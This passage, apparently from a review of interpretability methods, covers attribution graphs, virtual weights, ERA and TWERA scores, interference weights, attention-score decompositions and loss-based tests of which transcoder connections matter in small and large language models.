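Annotating a graph takes few resources, so it is practical to search many graphs for unexpected behaviour. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for short excerpts from Wikipedia, and another language model, GPT-5.4, selected ten for people to review. Two of these seemed interesting. In one, the text describes a highway that leaves a city and "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continues with "Fork". The graph contains features for rivers, though the text never mentions water, and Gemma's longer continuation names the Flathead River. The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead.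 But the North Fork is a river, so the river features might simply make "Fork" likely as the next word.

The pipeline never compares features between graphs, so two supernodes called "rivers" in different graphs may share only the name. The 1,000 annotated graphs therefore don't amount to a description of the model on 1,000 inputs.

### When groups share a name

A shared name can make separate structures look like one mechanism. In probe prompting, almost every state's graph is likely to contain a group named after the state, because the probes mention the state repeatedly. If we then call all fifty groups "the state step", the diagrams will match partly because of the probes and partly because we gave the groups the same label.

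Labels can also vary when the neurons stay the same. *ADAG* calls one cluster "Los Angeles California" in its steering results and "state tokens" in its list of descriptions, so a reader could think the mechanism is either narrow or general. In another experiment, on the larger Qwen3 32B, setting a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" on the Dallas question from nearly 100% to 1%.

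Swapping only the intermediate features tests whether groups with the same label really play the same role. If the model receives Minnesota's state features but not the features for its capital, it still has to get from Minnesota to Saint Paul. Birardi and Paulo's results for this swap, at the default strength, differ greatly between domains:

| Features swapped | Answer required | Success |
|---|---|---|
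| Book | Author | 63.3% |
| State | Capital | 24.1% |
| Company | Founder | 9.1% |
| Painter | Painter's first name | 1.1% |

All four domains have a group labelled as the intermediate step, but only the book features can be swapped reliably. Swapping the state features works for some pairs. For companies and painters, the shared label implies more generality than this test supports.

The low rates don't prove that the mechanisms differ, because the default strength was too high for many pairs. In the wider search, most successful swaps used a strength near 2.4 or 6.9 instead of 20. Gemma is also unlikely to name some capitals, such as those of Nevada and Maine, even without intervention. A successful swap doesn't show that the model looked up the capital in its usual way, since the state features may also raise the capital's logit directly.

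Patel and colleagues can't answer the same question with their steering, because they steer each supernode only on the prompt it came from. They could answer it with a version of the swap, for example by suppressing the "California" group on the Oakland prompt, activating the "Texas" group from the Dallas graph, and checking whether Gemma answers "Austin".

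## Reading connections from the weights alone

Merging graphs, clustering prompts and grouping features all start from what a model does on a chosen set of prompts. A researcher can instead start from the transcoder's weights, which don't change after training. If the weights give the "Texas" feature a strong positive connection to the "say Austin" feature, that connection exists on every prompt, including prompts nobody has tried. But every feature has some connection to nearly every later feature, and the weights alone don't show which connections the model ever uses.

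### The part of an edge that stays the same

Take a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, both at the same token position. Before the threshold, the target's input is the inner product of its encoder vector $W_{enc}^{t}$ with the residual stream. At each layer $\ell$, the source adds $a_s W_{dec}^{s,\ell}$ to the stream, where $a_s$ is its activation and $W_{dec}^{s,\ell}$ is its decoder vector for that layer. The stream is a running sum, so the source's total contribution to the target is

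$$\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left\langle a_s W_{dec}^{s,\ell},\, W_{enc}^{t} \right\rangle = a_s V_{st}, \qquad V_{st} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec}^{s,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \right\rangle$$

Suppose the source's decoder vectors are (1, 0) at one layer and (1, 2) at the next, and the target's encoder vector is (2, 1). The decoder vectors add up to (2, 2), so the virtual weight $V_{st}$ is 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6. If the source's activation is 0.5 on one prompt and 2 on another, it contributes 3 to the target on the first and 12 on the second, but the virtual weight is 6 on both.

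Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which one feature can influence another:

| Path | Route | Fixed | Changes with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-direct | Through the residual stream at one position | The virtual weight | The source's activation |
| Attention-direct | Through one or more attention heads | The matrices that transform what the heads copy | The source's activation and the attention patterns |
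| Indirect | Through other features | The weights of each link | Which of the features in between are active, and how strongly |

An edge in an attribution graph combines the residual-direct and attention-direct paths. If the two features are at different positions, the residual-direct part is zero, because only attention moves information between positions. (The normalization denominator also varies between prompts, but it is the same for all residual-direct edges into one target, so it doesn't affect their relative sizes.)

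Two groups described this split in 2024, before cross-layer transcoders were in use. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used ordinary transcoders, whose features each write to a single layer, so the virtual weight is the inner product of one decoder vector and one encoder vector. They wanted to answer questions that a single prompt can't settle. For example, a prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames would do the same.

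Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, called the constant factor "edge invariance". They argued that if one feature is the main cause of another on one input, we can largely expect it to activate the other on other inputs, unless features with negative connections intervene. A fixed weight guarantees that each unit of the first feature's activation contributes the same amount to the second, but not that the total will be enough to activate it.

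Dunefsky and Chlenski's group also tested how much they could learn about a feature without seeing any text that activates it. In nine "blind" case studies on GPT-2 small, they used only the weights and the activations on prompts whose text was hidden from them. One feature received input from a semicolon feature at the current token, and from features for years, surnames and opening brackets at earlier tokens. The group identified these input features from the weights, which show the vocabulary tokens that contribute to each one most strongly. For one surname feature, these included "kowski" and "chenko". The group guessed that the unknown feature was active on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the examples that activated it most strongly confirmed this. They needed the activations as well as the weights, because the activations showed which of the many possible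 connections were in use.

### Connections that exist but do nothing

A transcoder has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular. Almost any decoder vector will have a nonzero inner product with almost any later encoder vector, even if the two features never appear in the same text. A virtual weight that arises this way and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour is called an interference weight.

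Interference weights can be large by chance. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03 in size. But if we compare one direction with ten million random others, the closest will have a cosine of about 0.17. A feature in a large transcoder has millions of possible partners, so a few of its strongest connections will be coincidences.

Ameisen and colleagues show this with a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model. Its largest virtual weights include connections to another "say a game name" feature and to one for ultimate frisbee, both of which make sense. Many of the others are hard to interpret or have no clear relation to games.

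To see whether this was typical, the researchers took 1,000 features from graphs of addition prompts, computed all their virtual weights, and checked which connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Many never were, including a significant share of the pairs with positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile (the top one in a million, or about ten connections per feature if the transcoder has ten million features). Some of these pairs might still be active together in text outside the sample, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. The test also doesn't measure how much the interference harms the model, which later work has measured in a small model.

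### Weighting connections by use

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the model uses the connection. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\right] V_{st}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens in a dataset, and $\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise.

This is the same as merging a very large number of attribution graphs. On a token where the target is active, $a_s V_{st}$ is the residual-direct part of the edge from $s$ to $t$. If the target is inactive, the graph has no node for it, and the token contributes zero to ERA. ERA therefore averages the residual-direct part of the edge over all tokens and omits the attention-direct part. Because the graphs are unpruned, it also includes edges that had no effect on any output.

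Weak activations are often harder to interpret than strong ones, because a feature may be weakly active on many unrelated texts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Here is how the two measures score three pairs of features on a dataset of four tokens:

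| Pair | Virtual weight | Source activations | Target activations | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | 5 | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Working connection | 0.2 | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Inhibition | −5 | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |

For the working connection, the source's activations on tokens where the target is active add up to 6. Dividing by the four tokens gives 1.5, and multiplying by the virtual weight of 0.2 gives an ERA of 0.3. For TWERA, the products of the two activations average 3 and the target's activations average 1. Dividing the first average by the second and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.6. The first pair has a virtual weight 25 times as large, but both of its scores are zero because its features are never active together.

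The measures also differ for rare features. If we add four tokens on which neither feature is active, the ERA of the working connection halves to 0.15, but its TWERA stays at 0.6. A "say Austin" feature is active in very little text, so a consensus circuit over all fifty states would drop it. TWERA would help with these capital-city prompts because it scores the feature's inputs only on the tokens where the feature is active.

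When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the inputs and outputs of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA, the two connections that made sense stayed near the top and many unrelated ones disappeared. Similar global weights were interpretable for refusals in Haiku, where features for many specific categories of harm fed into the "harmful requests" features.

The drawback of TWERA is that its scores depend on the dataset as well as the weights. Many connections with tiny virtual weights get high scores because their features are often strongly active together. For example, two features that respond to the same phrase could get a high score even if one barely affects the other. Conversely, a connection used only in legal documents would score zero on a collection of recipes.

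Neither measure handles inhibition well. In the last row of the table, the source suppresses the target so effectively that the two are never active together. This suppression may be the most important thing the source does, yet the pair scores zero, just like the interference pair. The activations in the two rows are identical, so a statistic based only on when features are active together cannot distinguish successful suppression from two features that happen never to be active together. Single-prompt graphs have the same problem because they omit suppressed features by default.

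### Addition as a domain small enough to read

The other remedy is to study only features that are active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the addition of numbers from 0 to 99, starting from an attribution graph of Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

They could describe the features in this graph unusually precisely by plotting each one's activation on all 10,000 pairs of numbers, with one number on each axis. A feature that responds to a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and a feature that depends on the last digits appears as a grid. Each plot fully describes when its feature is active within this domain.

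In the graph, one path computes the last digit of the sum. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which promotes a "sum ends in 5" feature. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, some more precisely than others, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. The "sum ends in 5" and "sum near 92" features together promote a feature for sums that end in 95, and Haiku answers "95".

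The "_6 + _9" feature works like an entry in a lookup table, and the model needs such a step for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If we write this input as $f(x, y)$, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left must be above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. A general sum feature therefore can't be computed from the two numbers in one step, but it can be computed by combining several lookup features.

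Interventions on this prompt mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size estimates mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

To go beyond the one prompt, the researchers collected all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features. Most connections now made sense given the features' plots. For example, features for sums that end in 5 received input from "_6 + _9", as in the graph for 36 + 59, and also from "_7 + _8" and other lookup features with the right last digit. The weights showed the same pattern for other digits.

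Narrowing the domain works partly because it removes most opportunities for interference. 2,931 features form about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion in a dictionary of ten million features. The plots also make each connection easy to check, such as whether "_7 + _8" should promote a sum that ends in 5. Finally, the lookup and sum features interact at a single position, the "=" token, so virtual weights apply to them. The virtual weights don't cover the earlier step, in which attention copies information about both numbers to that token.

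Some interference can remain, because two features may each be active on many addition prompts but never on the same one. The intervention results also come from a single prompt. For the rest, the claim that the circuit is general depends on the weights of the transcoder, which may not compute sums exactly as the model does. (Some of these features are also active in text that isn't written as arithmetic, so addition isn't the full extent of what they do.)

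Doing the same is much harder for topics without an exact plot. Even on addition, the researchers mislabelled some features when they worked from ordinary text examples. For example, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because a number ending in 5 often followed. They expect worse confusion in areas such as refusal, where many features differ only in nuance. They also found most global connections outside addition hard to understand.

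### Describing features from their weights

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to separate useful connections from interference by size, then checked the result by running the model. Their method, WeightLens, describes a feature by the tokens that activate it:

1. Compute how strongly each token in the vocabulary feeds the feature directly, and keep the outliers. A token counts as an outlier if its score is at least 4 standard deviations above average in GPT-2 small, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

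2. Compute the feature's virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keep those above 3 standard deviations, and add the tokens that describe these earlier features to the list.

3. Run the model on the listed tokens and discard those that don't activate the feature.

The last step is essential because the candidate list for a feature in the middle of the model could contain hundreds of coincidences. Gemma's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. If their weights were normally distributed, about 22 features in each earlier layer would exceed 3 standard deviations by chance.

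After the check, 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small had a description, compared with 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. The rest mostly depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers. The researchers suggest this is because both models encode positions by rotating the vectors that attention uses, which adds another nonlinear step.

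They used a language model to compare these descriptions with ones based on texts that strongly activate each feature. The weight-based descriptions were usually clearer, and texts that matched them activated the features more reliably. But these descriptions scored lower on a measure of whether the feature is active only on matching texts. This suggests that a weight-based description is often right but incomplete, because it gives the tokens that activate a feature on their own and misses the contexts that also activate it.

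The check confirms that a token activates the feature, but not that the supposed connection causes the activation. A token could be listed because of an interference weight and still activate the feature through other connections. WeightLens therefore provides better evidence about what features represent than about the circuits that connect them.

For features that depend on context, the same paper proposes CircuitLens, which goes back to individual texts. For each text that activates a feature, it finds the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most. It discards contributors that appear in only a few texts, then clusters the texts by the Jaccard overlap of their remaining contributors. Gemma features averaged 1.05 clusters in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, and just under 3 in layers 12 and 21.

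If these clusters are real, a feature that recurs across prompts may be active for different reasons each time. Two attribution graphs could share a node without sharing the mechanism that activates it, and counting recurring features would not reveal the difference. But the number of clusters depends on the algorithm's settings, and the researchers note that better settings might merge some of them.

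### Concept circuits in image models

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them much as language models process tokens. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on three of them: CLIP, which learned from images with captions; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and a model trained on labelled images from the ImageNet dataset. They computed virtual weights and multiplied each by the share of cases in which both features were active:

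$$\hat{w}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(a_s > 0)\,\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\right] V_{st}$$

This is a simpler method related to ERA that ignores how strongly the features are active. For an object class, such as "school bus", the researchers start from the last-layer features most active on images of the class, then trace the strongest connections backward.

To test the result, they took 50 classes and replaced the ten features with the highest weights in each class's circuit by their average activations. The table gives the mean accuracy for different ways of choosing the ten:

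| Features ablated | CLIP | DINO | ImageNet-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by reweighted virtual weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Top ten by raw virtual weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation only | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

In all three models, the combined score found more important features than either of its parts. This is evidence that virtual weights contain information about the model that co-activation doesn't. If TWERA-like scores measured only co-activation, the last row would match the one for reweighted weights. The margin is large for CLIP but small for DINO, and random ablation raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The test also removes whole features, so it shows that the features matter for the class, but not that they matter through the connections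 in the circuit.

Chen and colleagues also use the weights to look for shortcuts, which are cues a model relies on even though they don't define the class. They look for features that have a high weight to a class's main feature but are rarely active with it on images of that class. This method found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier researchers had identified as shortcuts in ImageNet models. But interference can also produce a strong connection between features that are rarely active together. An automatic search would need a further test to distinguish the two, such as adding the graffiti feature to images of other vehicles and checking whether the model classifies them as "freight car".

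The paper also compares circuits from individual images to see what carries over between them. It uses a dataset in which water birds usually appear on water and land birds on land, so a classifier learns to rely on the background. The researchers found one circuit for images with water and one for images with land, then ablated every feature that appeared in only one of the two. Accuracy on water birds photographed on land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, while accuracy on land birds fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. Ablating the same number of random active features instead lowered accuracy on those water birds to 0.22. Keeping only the shared features worked because the researchers had chosen images that varied the background and kept the task the same.

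### What attention adds, and why it is hard to read

Virtual weights leave out every direct connection between different positions. On the Dallas prompt, if a "Texas" feature is active at the word "Dallas" and a "say Austin" feature is active at the last word, the edge between them passes entirely through attention, so it could be strong even if the virtual weight between the two features is zero.

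Calculating a fixed weight for each route through the heads is impractical because there are too many routes. At every layer, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through any one of the heads. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so there are 13 options at each layer and 13⁵ = 371,293 routes across five layers. In addition, a route matters only when its heads attend to the right positions, and the attention patterns change with every prompt.

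Researchers can sometimes read a single route from the weights if they already know which head to examine. Dunefsky and colleagues studied prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where GPT-2 small should continue with a later year. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 10 was important, and a trace of one prompt showed that this MLP received input through head 1 in layer 9. They then examined the fixed weights along this route. The most strongly connected features responded to two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens. This is good evidence that the route is specialised for numbers, but it doesn't explain why the head attends to the first year.

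To explain that, a researcher can divide the attention score among pairs of features. Suppose feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ at the current position, and feature $j$ has activation $b_j$ at an earlier one. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are their vectors in the residual stream and $W_{QK}$ is the head's combined query-key matrix, the score is

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(u_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, u_j\right)$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. The part in brackets doesn't depend on the prompt, so it is the attention counterpart of a virtual weight. If it is 0.5 for some pair, and the two activations are 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score. (In models that rotate query and key vectors to encode positions, it also depends on the distance between the tokens.) Franco and colleagues' ACC++ divides the same score among earlier components and directions in the head's weights, whereas this method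 uses features with readable descriptions.

Ge and colleagues used this formula in GPT-2 small to explain how an attention head copies part of a repeated word. At the second "Web" in a text about "WebM", the head attended to the earlier "M" mainly because a "Web" feature at the current position matched a "preceded by Web" feature at the "M".

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added such explanations to attribution graphs of Haiku. They also recorded how much each head contributes to an edge, which they call the head loading. To keep the number of routes manageable, they replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans one layer, so it can pass through several heads in parallel but not through a chain of heads in different layers. The drawback is that the MLP part of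 an edge is no longer linear, which may tie the graph even more closely to its prompt.

This method let the researchers explain why Haiku attended to "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, which the original graph didn't show. The responsible heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of where these heads attend, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

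A more surprising result came from asking Haiku to confirm the colour of a banana. It answered "Yes" when the question said yellow and "No" when the question said red. In both graphs, features at "banana" activated a later feature that determined the answer. Different heads carried this edge in each graph, and the banana features didn't explain the change in answer. "Concordance heads" attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and "discordance heads" did so when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". An ordinary attribution graph adds up the contributions of all heads, so it would hide the step that decided the answer.

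These explanations each cover a single prompt, and they are incomplete even for that prompt. A head's attention depends on the scores of all positions, so a high score for "banana" doesn't explain why another word didn't get a higher one. The number of feature pairs also grows with the square of the number of features, which makes a general map of attention even harder to filter for interference than a map of virtual weights. Kamath and colleagues warn that a head's label describes its role on the prompt they studied, and that the head may do other things on other prompts.

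The concordance and discordance heads have the strongest evidence for a wider role. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", in a prompt that shared no words with the one about bananas except the instruction to answer yes or no. Their weights are consistent with this behavior. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive for concordance heads, so a head's score tends to rise when the two positions contain similar information. For discordance heads they are mostly negative, so similar information tends to lower the score. Checking the eigenvalues requires no prompt or feature dictionary, but it doesn't show which kinds of agreement the heads can detect. Kamath and colleagues leave that question open.

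## Measuring which connections matter in a small model

ERA and TWERA move sensible-looking connections to the top of a feature's list, but some of these can have no effect, and connections that look strange can still help the model predict text. Checking the scores therefore requires a measure that doesn't depend on whether a person can explain the connection. One candidate is whether the loss, the quantity that training reduces, rises or falls when a researcher removes a single virtual weight. A language model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, measured in nats. If the average loss rises by 0.01 nats, the model is typically giving the correct tokens about 1% less probability.

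Anthropic researchers first tried this in an artificial network whose correct connections they knew, and later in a tiny language model.

### A network with known connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network to reproduce its own input. The input has 100 features, each active on 2% of the examples, and all of them have to pass through 20 dimensions:

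$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero. Multiplying the two matrices gives the virtual weights $U = W^{T}W$ from every input to every output. Ideally, each output would depend only on its own input, and the other virtual weights would be zero. But 100 directions can't all be perpendicular in 20 dimensions, which makes many of those other weights nonzero.

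The network can tolerate this interference because the bias and the ReLU filter out much of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

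When Olah's group trained a second network from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights were unrelated. Size alone separates the two kinds of weight fairly well in this example, which makes it easier than a language model. The researchers therefore built a harder one, where the network has to learn

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

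with 128 features and only 16 dimensions to pass them through. The matrix $A$ contains the true connections. It has eight blocks of 16 features, about a tenth of the entries within each block are nonzero, and everything outside the blocks is zero. Only about 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights therefore correspond to a true connection. In this network, real and interference weights overlap in size.

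Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the weight the network would have learned with enough room. The second counts a weight as interference if ablating it doesn't raise the loss. The definitions can give different results when features tend to occur together. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), the overlap between correlated features can reinforce the signal, so a weight that exists only because of the overlap might still lower the loss.

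The researchers counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, then tested how well scores that take less compute could find these weights. The scores were the size of the virtual weight, ERA, TWERA, and how often the connection was in use. They did better when judged by how much of the total loss effect they captured than by how many of the real weights they found. The note is informal, and the researchers ask readers to have low confidence in all its claims.

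In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the harder network, but they had to freeze the weights leading into the 16 dimensions to get the same behaviour. They then learned a score for each virtual weight by gradient descent. At each training step, they picked a random number of weights to keep, kept the highest-scoring ones, and adjusted the scores to lower the loss. The learned scores found the true connections much more reliably than ERA or TWERA.

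Arora and colleagues also object to testing weights one at a time, because weights interact. Suppose one connection adds 3 to a target, another subtracts 3, and their sources are always active together. Removing either one alone does damage, but removing both changes nothing. They therefore removed many weights at once, in order of their scores. With the best learned scores, the pruned network had a lower loss than the intact one, which is good evidence that some of the interference was harmful.

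### Expanding a one-layer transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) moves to a real language model small enough to expand completely. The model is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, an MLP of 1,024 neurons and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and can read up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It has about 2.9 million parameters, no biases and no normalization, and was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

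Most of the units that the connections link need no interpretation, because the inputs are tokens and positions and the outputs are logits for the same vocabulary. Only the MLP in between is hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace it. As in an attribution graph, they add the transcoder's error back at every token, but they don't attribute it to any weight.

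Without normalization, every path between two units is a fixed product of matrices. This gives six families of virtual weights:

| Family | What each weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current token or position to a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→Features | The current token or position to a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | A transcoder feature to a possible next token | 16.8 million |
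| Tokens→OV→Logits | A token or position that a head attends to, and a possible next token | 83.9 million |
| Tokens→OV→Features | A token or position that a head attends to, and a transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
| QK | Two tokens or positions, through a head's attention score | 104.9 million |

The last three families have a separate set of weights for each head. OV matrices determine what a head copies, and QK matrices determine where it attends. The model has about 331 million virtual weights in total, over 100 times its number of parameters. Training therefore couldn't set each virtual weight independently, and a change that improves one connection also alters many others.

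### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure the effectiveness and helpfulness of a virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much it improves the model's predictions.

Effectiveness estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's outputs with and without the weight:

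$$\text{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[a^{T} F a\right], \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - p p^{T}$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each of the 4,096 logits at a given token, and $p$ lists the model's probabilities for the next token. $\text{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of the entries of $a$, with each entry weighted by its token's probability. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. $F$, the Fisher information matrix, expresses the same variance in matrix form. The average $\mathbb{E}_x$ runs over about 537 million tokens of training text, and the factor of one half comes from the second-order approximation.

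If a weight feeds a single logit $j$, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. Suppose $s$ is 1. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 50% scores 0.125 nats, while a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.1% scores only 0.0045. The second weight is three times as large but has less than a twenty-fifth of the effect, because the rest of the model has already made its target so unlikely. If the source is active on only one token in a thousand, the average divides the score by a further thousand.

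For a weight that feeds a transcoder feature, the researchers first calculate how the feature's activation would change without the weight:

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(f_{pre} - sw)$$

where $f$ is the actual activation and $f_{pre}$ is the input before the threshold. They then multiply $\Delta f$ by the feature's effects on the logits to get $a$. This captures the inhibition that ERA and TWERA miss. For example, if a feature has a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.5, it is inactive. If one weight contributed −2 to that input, the feature would have had an activation of 2.5 without it, so $\Delta f$ is −2.5.

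Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the researchers ablate the weight. A positive value means that the loss rises, so the weight was helping. For a weight that feeds the logit of token $j$, the change at a given position is

$$\Delta \ell = \log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + sw\, \mathbb{1}_{j = t}$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. For a positive weight, the first term is always negative, because removing the weight frees some probability for other tokens. The second term counts only when $j$ is the correct token. If $sw$ is 1 and $p_j$ is 1%, the weight costs about 0.006 nats whenever $j$ is wrong and gains about 0.99 when $j$ is right. It helps overall only if $j$ is right more than about 6 times in 1,000.

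The researchers could estimate the effectiveness of all 331 million weights in a single pass over the text. Measuring helpfulness takes far more computation for the weights that don't feed the logits directly. It also requires a lot of data, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. They therefore measured it for selected examples and for random samples, using a billion tokens for the random samples.

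### What the largest weights do

In one example, the model has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". It correctly predicts "E", but none of its three main paths ranks "E" first. The highest-scoring token is " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and position, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score, while each path's top token gets low scores from the other two.

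Within the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so the second term of the helpfulness formula is always zero, and the weight increases the loss whenever it affects the output. The increase is small because other paths make "utions" very unlikely, and the weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "T" first and "E" second. The other top tokens are also capitals that could plausibly continue a word.

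This connection doesn't involve the transcoder, so it can't be explained by the researchers having found the wrong features. Someone could raise that objection to the interference between features in Haiku.

Unlike those for "IN", the largest raw weights of a transcoder feature for Chinese text are helpful. They go to the full stop used in East Asian writing and to tokens that encode the first bytes of Chinese characters. The strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". Sorting by effectiveness hardly changes this list, so no filter was needed. But a researcher could not tell from the raw weights alone which of the two features' lists to trust.

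Effectiveness also doesn't reliably separate helpful weights from harmful ones. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest raw weights go to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some of the feature's most harmful weights stay near the top among helpful ones.

The weights into a feature can be even more misleading. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in blocks of code that declare variables. Its largest positive inputs from the direct path come from token positions, but attention supplies position inputs of nearly the same size and the opposite sign, so the two almost cancel. The remainder is roughly constant and at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. Looking only at the direct path would therefore make the feature seem to depend on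 position much more than it does. This is a natural example of the joint effects that Arora and colleagues warn about.

The direct weights that most affect this feature are mainly negative ones from spaces and other whitespace tokens. On both these tokens and line breaks, attention brings in evidence that the text is code. Because of the negative weights, it takes much more of this evidence to activate the feature on spaces and other whitespace, so the feature is strongly active only on line breaks.

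To see whether the examples were typical, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, with extra samples at the extremes of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Very high effectiveness is therefore good evidence that a weight is helpful, but moderate effectiveness is not.

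### How many weights the model needs

The researchers next removed weights in order of effectiveness, lowest first, and measured the loss on text they hadn't used for training. Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by 0.0001 nats, removing 70% raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats, which is 4.94 lower than the 8.32 it would get by guessing evenly among all 4,096 tokens. Removing 85% of the weights loses only 1.4% of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights first instead raised the loss more at every level of removal.

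But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights. Keeping only 1%, roughly the number of parameters in the original transformer, made the predictions much worse.

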